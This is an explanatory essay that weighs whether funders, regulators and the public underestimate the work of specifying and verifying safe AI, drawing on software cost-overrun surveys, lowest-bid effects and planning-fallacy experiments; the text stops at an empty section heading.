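# How well outsiders estimate the difficulty of specifying and verifying safety-critical AI systems

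## The claim, its terms and the argument behind it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or do comparable harm. Examples include aircraft controls and radiotherapy machines, and many people now count advanced AI among them. Such a system has to be specified and verified as well as made to work. Specification means stating what the system must and must not do, precisely enough for others to check. Verification means showing that the finished system meets that specification.

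Most of the people who pay for safety-critical AI systems to be specified and verified, or who decide whether that work is good enough, have never done it. People in AI safety often say that these outsiders greatly underestimate how much work it takes. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, made a related complaint about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It argued that the field has fewer researchers than it appears to from outside. A head count can settle that question, but the amount of work needed has to be forecast, and someone could get the head count right and the forecast badly wrong.

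The forecast matters to anyone who has to approve funding or set deadlines. A funder who underestimates the work may run out of money with the system half checked, and a regulator who does so may set a deadline that companies can meet only by checking less. The size of the job also affects which policy makes sense. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, a 2026 post, argues that clear evidence of a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, would justify a dramatic increase in funding. It also argues that clear evidence that the problem resembled the hardest open problems in mathematics would make an enforced pause in AI development the only rational course. The second inference is open to dispute, but money plainly helps more with some hard problems than with others.

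### Who counts as an outsider

Insiders do the work or directly manage it, while outsiders judge it without doing either. Outsiders differ a good deal in the information they have.

A funder typically sees proposals, budgets and progress reports, and so knows what earlier work cost but often not why. Some funders also have little technical help. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) noted in *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* that public bodies often have few employees with skills in IT and project management. A regulator knows the rules and the accident record, and reads the evidence that many companies submit, but seldom sees a log of the hours behind it. Members of the public know a product from using it and hear about the checking mainly when something goes wrong. An expert in another field, such as a bridge engineer, knows how much work careful checking takes in that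 field, but that knowledge may or may not transfer to AI systems.

Members of a single supply chain can also be insiders on different questions. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US standards agency for a standard on testing AI, points out that a developer understands its model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it. The end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight. So a developer may be an insider on whether a model meets its specification, but close to an outsider on whether that specification suits a hospital that buys the model.

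### Effort, cost, time and difficulty

Effort is the amount of work, in person-hours or person-years. Cost is the money spent, including equipment and computing as well as wages. Calendar time is how long the work takes from start to finish. A project can easily be high on one of these and low on another. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* gives rough figures, produced with the help of AI models, for some famous undertakings. Making steam engines reasonably safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries. Apollo and the rocketry that led up to it took about 3.5 million person-years over 69 years, which is more than a hundred times the effort in about a third of the time.

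Difficulty, by contrast, is how likely a competent attempt is to fail and whether anyone knows a method that would succeed. Nobody has solved P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, although an attempt costs little more than a mathematician's salary. The same post estimates the work on it so far at only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years.

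The expected effort to solve a problem depends on the chance that each attempt succeeds. As an invented example, suppose one attempt takes two person-years and has a one in ten chance of success, independent of other attempts. The expected effort is then 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 person-years. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is 2,000 person-years. If no known method works, this calculation gives no answer, so no one can yet give a funder an estimate of the effort.

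A scale that AI researchers often use to describe the difficulty of alignment can be misleading. Chris Olah of Anthropic, an AI company, drew the possible difficulty as a line from trivial, through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, to impossible. By the post's figures, P versus NP has so far taken less work than steam-engine safety did, so the line cannot be a scale of effort. Beyond Apollo, according to the post, the scale tracks how far a problem needs a new idea that money and staff cannot simply produce. Two people can therefore agree that safe AI is "harder than Apollo" while one means that it needs more paid staff and the other means that nobody knows how to do it.

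### Estimates, bids, budgets and targets

An estimate is the effort, cost or time that someone thinks most likely, but people also use the word for several other numbers. Moløkken-Østvold separates the most likely effort from the plan, which a manager may keep optimistic to encourage efficient work; from the budget, which often includes a buffer for risk; and from the bid, which is meant to win a contract. A target differs from all of these because it describes what a business or a government wants. *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, from Microsoft Press, observes that a target can be desirable or even mandatory without being achievable.

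Confusing an estimate of the most likely effort with a budget can mislead public debate. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold give an example in *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*. In a 2003 survey in Norway, two of them compared the effort that software projects took with the effort the suppliers had thought most likely. The day after they presented the results, the country's largest morning newspaper reported on its front page that government IT projects overran by six billion kroner a year. Members of parliament cited the research as evidence of wasted public money. But the survey had not examined budgets, which usually include a buffer, so the overrun against budget may have been much smaller. The public argument was then mostly about whether to believe the number.

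In AI safety, too, a small budget is weak evidence that the funder's estimate was low, because the funder may know what the work costs and decline to pay for it.

### Specification, verification and validation

A lift in a private house has a swinging door on the landing and a second door or gate on the car. A small child caught between the two when both are shut can be crushed when the car moves. A specification might be that the gap between the doors shall be no more than five inches. Verification means measuring the gap. Validation means checking whether the specification describes what people need, in this case whether a five-inch gap keeps children out. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* separates the two in the same way. Verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended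 setting.

The American lift code allowed gaps of up to five inches between the doors from 1981 until 2017, Kaye (2019) of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission explained in *Statement Of Commissioner Elliot F. Kaye on the Deadly Hazard*. Safety experts agree that a child can become trapped in a gap of more than four inches, so a lift could comply fully with the code and still be dangerous. Buerkle wrote in *Acting Chairman Ann Marie Buerkle’s Letter* that the Commission's staff knew of nine incidents, including five deaths from entrapment.

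Verification also went wrong. When lifts began to have folding car doors, manufacturers and installers recommended measuring the gap to the peaks of the folds and ignoring the valleys, and inspectors often followed this advice. Filippone and Koshak, in *Solutions Needed to Ensure Children's Safety*, describe a lift where a three-year-old boy suffered permanent brain damage. Its gap was under five inches at the peaks and over seven in the valleys.

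Wisconsin DSPS, the state's safety regulator, describes the newer rule as requiring that a ball four inches across not fit between the closed doors. This is a better specification partly because it includes a test that accounts for the valleys in the doors. Even for this one number on one door, validation is not quite finished. By the body measurements that Filippone and Koshak cite, a four-inch gap would exclude 95% of children aged 25 months or more, but that figure does not cover younger children.

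### Measuring a bad estimate

Suppose a team estimates a project at 1,000 hours and it takes 2,000. The overrun is the actual figure minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, which is (2,000 − 1,000) ÷ 1,000, or 100%. Many studies divide by the actual figure instead, which gives 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%. Both percentages correctly describe the same project, so a reader who compares 50% from one study with 100% from another may see a difference that doesn't exist.

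Dividing by the actual figure has another drawback. Moløkken-Østvold adds the example of a project that takes only 500 hours, half the estimate. Its error on that measure is 100%, twice that of the project that took double the estimate. He prefers a balanced measure, which divides the error by the smaller of the estimate and the actual figure. The table adds an extreme case.

| Estimate: 1,000 hours | Takes 500 | Takes 2,000 | Takes 10,000 |
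|---|---|---|---|
| Overrun | −50% | 100% | 900% |
| Size of error relative to actual | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Size of balanced error | 100% | 100% | 900% |

When a team underestimates, its error relative to the actual figure never reaches 100%, so this measure makes even severe underestimates look mild. The direction of the errors also matters, because the claim is about bias. Outsiders whose guesses are far off, but too high as often as too low, are inaccurate but not biased.

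Even an honest estimator who gives the most likely figure for each job will overrun on average. Projects can run over without limit but cannot take less than zero time, so the possible outcomes extend much further above the estimate than below it. For example, a job might have a 60% chance of needing 1,000 hours, a 25% chance of 1,500 and a 15% chance of 3,000. The most likely figure is 1,000 hours, but the average is 1,425. A team that always gave the most likely figure for such jobs would overrun by 42.5% on average, even if it judged the odds correctly.

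These sums are also valid only if the team delivered everything covered by its estimate. Grimstad and colleagues recall a project of about 40 people with a deadline that could not move. The team fell two weeks behind but still delivered every function on time and on budget by cutting the testing. A survey would have recorded a nearly perfect estimate. This kind of error is a problem for safety work because testing is part of verification.

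### The argument

The case for saying that outsiders judge too low has five premises.

1. People who estimate software projects usually underestimate the effort.
2. People at a distance from the work underestimate it more than those who do it.
3. In safety-critical projects, estimators misjudge specification and verification worst.
4. Advanced AI is harder to specify and verify than those systems, and new tools do not cancel the difference.
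5. Outsiders have not allowed for this.

Therefore outsiders underestimate the work of specifying and verifying safe AI.

Records of many finished projects could test premise 1 if they compare the actual effort with the effort judged most likely before work began. They would support the premise if the overruns were larger than skewed outcomes alone would produce, and count against it if overruns and underruns roughly balanced.

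Premise 2 needs a sharper test, in which insiders and outsiders estimate the same task and the outcome is known. Neither group can safely be presumed more accurate. Insiders are prone to the planning fallacy, expecting their own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar ones ran late. An outsider with no plan to study may reason from past projects (the outside view), where an insider reasons from the plan at hand (the inside view). MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, also warned that closeness to a technology and confidence in it are not related in a simple way, though confidence in a technology is not the same as an estimate of hours.

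A total overrun does not support premise 3, because it does not show where the extra hours went. Testing the premise requires records that break down both the estimate and the outcome by activity. If most of the growth were in hardware or management, the premise would be false.

Premise 4 makes two assertions, and both must hold. In support of the first, NIST notes that some requirements for AI systems cannot be made concrete enough to verify, and that formal verification of large models, meaning mathematical proof that they meet a specification, was not generally achievable as of 2025. The second assertion fails if AI tools reduce the work of writing specifications, tests and proofs faster than the task grows, even if the task once looked hard. The tools would have to reduce the work on the properties that matter for safety, since an easy proof about a small component may leave most of the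 work still to be done.

The evidence on premise 5 has to come from outsiders themselves, both from what they say when asked how hard the problem is and from how much money and time they set aside for it. Outsiders who already expect a very long job, or who add a generous margin because they know they cannot judge the difficulty, would count against the premise.

Some premises matter more than others. Without premise 2, outsiders could still underestimate the work, but no more than insiders do. Without premise 5, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a job can be enormous and everyone can know it. If there were direct proof that outsiders' estimates are too low, the other four premises would do little more than explain why.

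That direct proof is not available, because measuring an overrun requires an actual figure and nobody has yet shown an advanced AI system to be safe at a known cost. Insiders disagree, so their opinions can't replace it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger argued that researchers had not yet met the hardest parts of the problem, such as overseeing systems smarter than the people in charge of them. He thought a job the size of the Apollo program was still very possible. A few months later, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had left his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Until someone finishes the job, researchers can score only estimates for other systems and for nearer AI milestones whose dates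 have passed.

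## How far software projects overrun, and why funders approve low estimates

Ordinary software projects end, unlike the work of making advanced AI safe, so researchers can compare the actual effort and time with the estimates. Moløkken-Østvold and Magne Jørgensen reviewed ten surveys of such comparisons, all from Western countries. Between 60% and 80% of projects exceeded their estimated effort or schedule, and the average effort overrun was 30–40%. The surveys were not of high quality. None used a random sample, response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%, and nearly all relied on mailed questionnaires.

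The 2003 survey that made the front page in Norway had better data. Moløkken-Østvold and colleagues visited 18 software companies, interviewed managers about their most recent projects, and obtained usable records for 42 completed ones. Of these, 32 (76%) took more effort than the managers had thought most likely at the start, eight took less, and two matched the estimate exactly. The average overrun was 41% and the median 21%. The worst project took almost three times its estimated effort.

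A funder paying for all 42 projects would have cared more about the total overrun. Adding up the hours in Moløkken-Østvold's project list gives about 100,400 estimated and 131,200 actual, an overrun of 31%. This is lower than the average overrun per project because the largest project, at more than 28,000 hours, ran only 5% over. In a later article, *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*, Jørgensen also put the typical average overrun at about 30% and saw no convincing evidence that estimates had improved over the years.

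Part of this overrun comes from skewed outcomes rather than bad judgment, and the size of that part depends on how much outcomes vary. If outcomes are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the average outcome is e^(1.5*s*²) times the most likely one. For the 42 Norwegian projects, *s* is about 0.37. Perfect estimates of the most likely effort would then have produced an average overrun of about 23%, with 64% of projects running over. The actual figures were 41% and 76%.

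By this rough calculation, skewed outcomes explain a little over half of the average overrun, and low estimates explain the rest. Skew would explain less if some of the scatter came from inconsistent estimators rather than unpredictable projects. The split is uncertain because the data cover only 42 projects, but premise 1 (that people who estimate software projects usually underestimate the effort) still seems to hold, though the underestimation is milder than it appears in the raw figures.

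Jørgensen offers a plausible reason for the part of the overrun that skew doesn't explain. He suspected that developers who give their "most likely" figure imagine a week without interruptions. In one experiment, he asked 53 developers to estimate the hours needed for a small program. One group first estimated the hours under ideal conditions, then gave the most likely hours after he reminded them that real work has disturbances. The other group gave only the most likely hours. The developers' ideal and most likely figures differed little, and those who started with the ideal case gave higher and more realistic estimates of the most likely hours. Two further experiments had the same result.

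### The Standish figure

The Standish Group, an American consultancy, published its first *Chaos Report* in 1994, and writers still quote its average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found that Standish's own publications described this figure in at least three ways: as the overrun of projects that finished late, over budget or incomplete; as the overrun of those projects and cancelled ones together; and as total cost relative to the estimate. A project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%, so the third definition cuts the overrun by more than half. They also checked 50 web documents that quoted the number, and found that half gave an overrun of 189% and half gave the equivalent of 89%.

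Standish's breakdown of projects by size of overrun also implies an average of about 89%, so the larger number may be a mistake. But 89% is far above what other surveys found. One likely reason is that Standish, by its own later account, had asked executives to "share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than planned. When Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold asked how Standish had chosen its projects, the company replied that telling them would be like giving its business away. Standish's later reports put the average at 142% for 1996 and 69% for 1998, and the two researchers doubted that the industry had halved its overruns in two years.

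An inflated average overrun can make people complacent as well as alarmed. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen mention a report on a project that overran by 146%. Its writers thought this was not so bad, because they took the industry average to be 189%.

### Why an average misleads a funder

If projects overrun by a third on average, adding a third to every estimate would still work badly for funders, because a minority of projects produces most of the overrun. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone contribute 200 ÷ 6, or about 33 percentage points, to the average. Since this is more than the full 27%, the other five in six must have come in about 8% under their estimates on average.

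*Overspend?* (2013), an analysis of public-sector IT projects, divides the projects into four groups. The last group's share in the table is what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Group | Share of projects | Typical cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 0% |
| Over budget | 28% | 47% |
| "Black swans" | 18% | 130% |
| "Starved" | about 23% | −75% |

Weighting each figure by its share gives an average overrun of about 19%, which isn't close to the typical result in any of the four groups.

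A larger dataset shows more extreme overruns. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compares estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost exactly what its owners had estimated, but the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate, and the most extreme cost 280 times. The most extreme project was a small job to customise workflow software, budgeted at $1,500, that ended up costing $425,000, so the ratio makes the overrun sound more ruinous than it was.

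Among projects that cost more than double their estimates, the ratio of final cost to estimate fits a power law, under which very large values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. The fitted probability that such a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3, which is about 12% for ten times the estimate. On average, these projects cost almost nine times their estimates. Further out, the tail is so heavy in places that the fitted curve has no finite average, so the sample average would not stabilize as more projects were added.

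Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. They simulated projects with 300 components, let a single component overrun, and passed the overrun on to everything connected to it. The simulated totals also followed a power law. This shows the explanation could work, but they did not test it on real projects.

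Their data also conflict with the older surveys. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, whereas 60–80% of projects in Moløkken-Østvold's review ran over. The conflict probably comes partly from differences in measurement. The Norwegian survey compared hours worked with the hours that managers privately thought most likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared money spent with the figure in the final business case, which was negotiated within the organisation and sometimes included a small reserve. Managers can also meet a cost figure by delivering less. The samples differ too. Only 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and firms that keep good records may run better projects. The dataset also excludes terminated projects.

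If the surveys of effort are right, the estimate given as most likely is usually somewhat low. If the cost data are right, the typical estimate is fine, but a minority of projects go badly wrong. A funder can spread that risk across hundreds of projects, but not when it has only one large project.

### Estimates since AI began to write code

All of those projects finished before AI models could write much software. The best-known test of how well people predict the effect of AI tools comes from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their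 time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) expresses the result as an overrun of about 56% on the time the developers had expected. It contrasts this with a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a small, self-contained exercise 56% faster with the tool.

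The tools in METR's trial are almost two years old, and AI models have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) published early results from a second trial in February. Developers returning from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true saving was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

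Self-reported gains are much larger. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected.

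The largest savings also tend to rest on estimates. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes a team that logged 35.2 hours on a project that it thought would take professionals 329 hours without AI. This is a ninefold saving, but nobody built the project without AI, so there is no actual figure to compare with the 329 hours. The AI models' estimates of effort were sometimes too optimistic. The team had to redo much more work when it prompted a model for a feature directly than when it wrote a specification first.

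*ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software written by AI agents, observes that productivity studies generally measure how much human effort AI saves compared with fully human development. They leave out the effort of evaluating the AI's suggestions and the later cost of maintaining its code. This omission is the main problem with such comparisons for safety-critical work. People who estimate from old records may now overestimate the coding effort, while those who go by how fast the coding feels may underestimate the whole job.

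### The customer's own number

A low estimate does little harm until someone approves it. Funders choose which estimates to accept, and they can also influence the estimates they receive through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard. In a hypothetical case, a supplier privately thinks a job needs 2,000 hours. The customer mentions expecting about 1,000, and the supplier, wanting to be reasonable, settles on 1,500. If the supplier's private estimate was right, the project will overrun by 33%, entirely because of the customer's remark.

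Jørgensen and Dag Sjøberg studied how customers' expectations affect software estimates. Moløkken-Østvold draws on their work to suggest that managers may not notice this effect. In two surveys he reviewed, only 8% and 16% of respondents said they set estimates by the price needed to win the work. He thinks others may do so without realising it, or without regarding it as an estimation method.

Managers can have the same effect by asking outright for a lower figure. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen had seen many projects begin with realistic estimates, which managers found unacceptably high and pressed the estimators to reduce. The overruns were later recorded as the result of optimism.

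A low starting number doesn't always lower an estimate, though. Developers in Jørgensen's experiments who began with a figure for ideal conditions gave higher final estimates, apparently because they used that figure as a contrast. Starting from a statistical minimum, which the project had only a 5% chance of beating, did not help in the same way. So a funder could reasonably withhold its budget and ask each supplier for two figures, one for a project without problems and one for a normal project.

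### What choosing the lowest bid does

Competitive tenders can produce overruns even if every bidder is honest and unbiased. Suppose a job will cost 100 and five firms estimate it independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Each firm bids its estimate, and the funder takes the lowest bid. The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning bid averages 100 − 1.16 × 20, or about 77. The project still costs 100, which is about 30% more than the average winning bid.

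More bidders make this worse, and so does a job that is harder to estimate.

| Number of bidders | Lowest bid and overrun, standard deviation 10 | Lowest bid and overrun, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 (6%) | 89 (13%) |
| 5 | 88 (13%) | 77 (30%) |
| 10 | 85 (18%) | 69 (44%) |

The funder in this example could get the right estimate by averaging the five bids, which gives about 100. Its mistake is to treat the lowest bid as a forecast as well as a price. In real tenders, firms may share the same mistakes, so that their bids scatter less and the average is wrong too. Experienced firms may also add a margin because they know that winning bids tend to be too low. Moløkken-Østvold cites a study of software bidding in which the least experienced contractors bid lowest, so a funder that looks only at price may be choosing inexperienced contractors.

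His Norwegian data allow a rough check on how much this matters. Companies developing software for their own use do not normally choose the cheapest of several outside bids. The 14 completed in-house projects on his list overran by 33% on average, compared with 45% for the 28 done for outside clients. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few projects it could easily be chance. Because the in-house projects still overran by 33%, most of the overrun would probably remain if funders stopped choosing the lowest bid.

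A firm that has won a contract with too low a bid may drop functions, charge for changes to the original request, or cut back on testing, so the shortfall doesn't always appear as a higher bill.

### Error or lie?

Some researchers think that many low estimates are deliberate. Bent Flyvbjerg, who later led the work on IT overruns, studied public transport projects with two colleagues in 2002. Moløkken-Østvold reports that 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. The errors did not shrink over time or depend on the estimation method. Flyvbjerg argued that estimates would have improved if the cause were inexperience or poor technique. He concluded that promoters lie about costs to get their projects approved.

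The motive to give low estimates is real, but honest error could produce the same pattern. In the lowest-bid example, winning bids tend to be too low even if no bidder is dishonest or optimistic. Something similar can happen when a government chooses among projects. If planners make honest mistakes in both directions, the projects whose costs they underestimate will look like the best value, and the government will tend to approve those. Experience doesn't reduce this effect, because each new choice favors low estimates again.

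People can also fail to learn from overruns because they blame circumstances, such as a difficult client, and so see little reason to change how they estimate. For *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error*, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold interviewed eight managers at one Norwegian company and collected reports on 68 mostly small projects. Staff tended to blame inaccurate estimates on things outside their control and to credit accurate ones to their own skill and experience.

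The Norwegian survey suggests that lying doesn't fully explain low estimates, at least for software. It used companies' internal figures, not the ones they had shown clients to win work, and the internal figures were still too low on average. Optimism isn't a full explanation either. In *Planning for the planning fallacy*, Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012) looked at about 4,000 American and British projects in two datasets. Practically every project in one dataset went over budget, while the other showed little or no bias in cost or time. The researchers took this as a sign that optimism isn't the only cause, since it should have affected both datasets. A cleaner test of lying would compare what promoters privately expect with what they submit for approval.

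### Public and private clients

Software projects appear to overrun more when the client is a public body. In the Norwegian survey, projects for public clients overran by 67% on average and those for private clients by 21%, with medians of 53% and 7%. The researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times. The public and private projects were almost the same size on average, and the suppliers had estimated them in similar ways.

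Moløkken-Østvold and his colleagues looked for causes in official reports, their own experience and project managers' accounts. Several concern how governments approve spending. Norway's annual budget tended to trim running costs across the board while setting aside extra money for political priorities, so an official with a modest software project might get funding more easily by making it bigger and more ambitious. Ministers wanted results before the next election. Procurement rules, or officials' cautious reading of them, favoured the cheapest bid, and an official who chose it could later say he had followed the rules.

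Another suspected cause was the shortage of IT skills in public bodies. By one count, only 0.07% of more than 100,000 Norwegian government employees held a master's degree in computing, although the register probably missed some. In Britain, the number of IT practitioners in government fell from 12,000 to under 3,000 in five years.

How much flexible methods, in which a team delivers software in stages and adjusts the plan as it goes, reduce overruns may depend on the client. For private clients, projects run this way came in 2% under estimate on average, while those that followed a fixed sequence overran by 40%. For public clients, flexible projects overran by 58% and fixed-sequence projects by 74%. Suppliers said that public clients were slow to make decisions and give feedback, which flexible methods depend on. But suppliers had an interest in blaming the client, and each of the four groups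 had only eight to 13 projects.

Other studies are less clear-cut. A British survey found public and private projects equally likely to fail. In the larger dataset of Flyvbjerg and colleagues, public projects cost 2.1 times their estimates on average and private ones 1.4 times, but the medians were 1.0 and 0.9. The typical public project there stayed on budget, and extreme cases raised the average. The evidence seems to support a higher average overrun for public funders, but not a 67% overrun on a typical public project.

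### Corrections and whether they work

The best-known correction is reference class forecasting, a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner collects finished projects similar to the new one, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. If 80 of 100 similar projects finished within 1.5 times their estimates, adding 50% to the new estimate would give roughly an 80% chance of staying within budget.

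Flyvbjerg proposed a simpler version, in which officials add a standard percentage, an "optimism bias uplift", according to the type of project. Britain's Department for Transport adopted such uplifts, and the Treasury issued guidance on optimism bias in 2003. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues object that the percentages are too specific, since an uplift for one kind of bridge won't help with another kind. They also think that contractors will game the uplifts. A contractor who knows that officials will add 25% can submit 80 instead of an honest estimate of 100, and the uplift will bring the figure back to 100. An uplift calculated from the one of their two datasets in which nearly every project overran would also have given far too much money to the projects in the other.

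NASA sets the budgets of its large projects so that the chance of finishing within both cost and schedule reaches a chosen level, typically 70%. Unlike a single figure, this makes the risk of an overrun explicit, but it doesn't show how large the overrun could be. The job in the earlier example might need 1,000, 1,500 or 3,000 hours. A budget at 70% confidence would be 1,500 hours, and the job would still have a 15% chance of needing twice that. The method also depends on unbiased probabilities. If the project's own planners supply them, the planners' optimism will make the budget too low.

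Heavy tails limit uplifts in the same way. If a funder had added 27% to each of the 1,471 estimates that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied, the one project in six that overran by 200% would still have cost more than twice its enlarged budget. Most of the other projects would have had more money than they needed, and their managers might well have spent it.

The evidence that corrections work is better for individual techniques than for official schemes. Jørgensen lists several techniques that reduced underestimation in studies without removing it: thinking through pessimistic scenarios, making better use of past data, and choosing estimators with highly relevant experience. Moløkken-Østvold found in an experiment that estimates became less optimistic after group discussion. Official uplifts are harder to assess because a bigger budget automatically reduces the recorded overrun. A fall in overruns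 after a government introduces uplifts would therefore not show that estimating had improved. A fair test would compare the original estimates, before the uplift, with what the projects finally cost.

To use any of these methods, a funder of AI safety work would need a reference class of similar finished projects, and none exist. Ordinary software projects are the obvious substitute. They suggest that the estimate given as most likely will be too low by perhaps a third on average, with a small chance of being wrong by a factor of several. But those figures cover whole projects, so they don't show whether specification and verification overran more than programming did.

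## Whether distance from the work makes estimates worse

Most of the estimates in the software surveys came from people close to the work. Under Premise 2, people further away would have guessed even lower. The best-known psychological account of bad forecasts suggests they would have guessed higher, because they have no plan of their own to believe in. The experiments had mixed results, and several found no difference in bias.

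### The planning fallacy

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979 and traced it to the inside view. People who take this view think through the steps of their own task and tend to neglect how long similar tasks took.

Suppose a team has to check the software in a medical pump. The team lists twelve tests, allows a week for each, and forecasts twelve weeks. If checking each of the last ten pumps took between 18 and 30 weeks, the outside view gives a forecast of about 24 weeks, even though nobody can yet say what will cause the delay.

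In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 students when they would submit their theses. On average, those who finished before the records closed had predicted 34 days and took 56. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half had finished by that date.

In a classroom survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. They seem to have discounted this experience partly by blaming each delay on something unlikely to happen again. In another experiment, before some students made a forecast, the researchers had them work out how their usual problems could delay the next assignment. These students were no longer too optimistic on average, but their individual forecasts were no more accurate. *Backward planning*, a later paper,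 notes that researchers have found the same optimism in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

If absorption in a plan causes the error, an outsider should be less prone to it. *Planning Fallacy*, an online essay, advises planners to ask an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, and to accept the answer however long it sounds. This advice depends on the outsider's experience, and many funders and most members of the public don't know how long similar projects took.

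### Forecasting someone else's finish date

Buehler and colleagues tested outsiders directly in the last of their five studies. They had already asked 41 students to forecast when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. They then asked another 123 students, three for each original student, to forecast when that student would finish. All of these observers saw the instructions, the deadline and the student's own forecast. Some also read the student's written plans, some read how long the student's similar work had taken before, and some read both.

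The students doing the assignment predicted 5.5 days on average, the observers predicted 8.5, and the work took 6.8. The observers were therefore too pessimistic, and they were no more accurate than the students. Their forecasts missed by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, though that difference could be due to chance.

Both groups wrote down their thoughts as they made their forecasts. Of the 41 students doing the assignment, 93% mentioned their plans, 10% mentioned possible problems, and only one mentioned past experience, which was a success. Among the observers, 48% mentioned the student's past record and about 43% mentioned possible problems. The observers also gave the deadline more weight, predicting 11.7 days when two weeks were allowed, compared with the students' 7.4.

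A funder might prefer the observers' forecasts even though they were no more accurate. About 68% of the students finished by the date an observer predicted, compared with 29% by the date they predicted themselves. If running late is much worse than setting aside too much time, a forecast that is usually too long is better.

The experiment measured calendar days, though, and most of the delay on a short assignment probably comes from putting it off. About a quarter of the observers mentioned the student's character. People can correctly guess that a stranger will procrastinate without knowing how hard the stranger's job is, so this result is weak evidence of whether outsiders can judge the effort in a safety case.

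The observers also knew the student's own forecast and could add to it. A funder reading a proposal is in much the same position, unlike a member of the public who has never seen a plan. The observers had nothing to gain from an early finish either. *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (Roy, Christenfeld and Jones, 2012) describes a study in which people who expected a tax refund predicted earlier completion dates for their tax forms than people who didn't, but submitted them no earlier. An outsider who badly wants a system to be ready, such as a funder or minister, may be optimistic in the same way.

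### Watching someone do the task

In a cleaner comparison by Roy and colleagues, two students sat across a table from each other, and a coin toss decided which would do a task and which would watch. The task was either counting out 250 sheets of paper or looking for spelling mistakes in a one-page story. In half the sessions, both students privately wrote down beforehand how long they thought the task would take the one doing it.

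Both groups underestimated the paper-counting task, which took 7 minutes. The median forecast was 5 minutes among those doing it and 4 among those watching. Both overestimated the spelling task, which took 4 minutes, with forecasts of 5.5 minutes from those doing it and 6 from those watching. Across 106 pairs, the researchers found no sign that either role made people more biased.

The forecasts of the students doing the task had a correlation of 0.38 with the actual times, so those who expected to be slow tended to be slow. The observers' forecasts had a correlation of about zero. Among other pairs, who gave their estimates after the task, the correlation was about 0.55 for both roles, so a few minutes of watching had removed the observers' disadvantage.

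Roy and colleagues also reviewed five earlier studies. In two, the people doing the task were more optimistic than observers, and in three the groups were equally biased. None found observers more optimistic, which counts against premise 2. In one of the five, by Jørgensen in 2004, people who were going to work on a real software project made more accurate predictions about it than people who were not, but neither group was more optimistic than the other.

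Doers and watchers may be equally biased because the bias comes from the task itself, such as its length. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. But students overestimated the spelling task although it took about four minutes, so length can't be the whole explanation. It would also be rash to extrapolate from tasks this short to projects that take years.

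### Technical and non-technical staff

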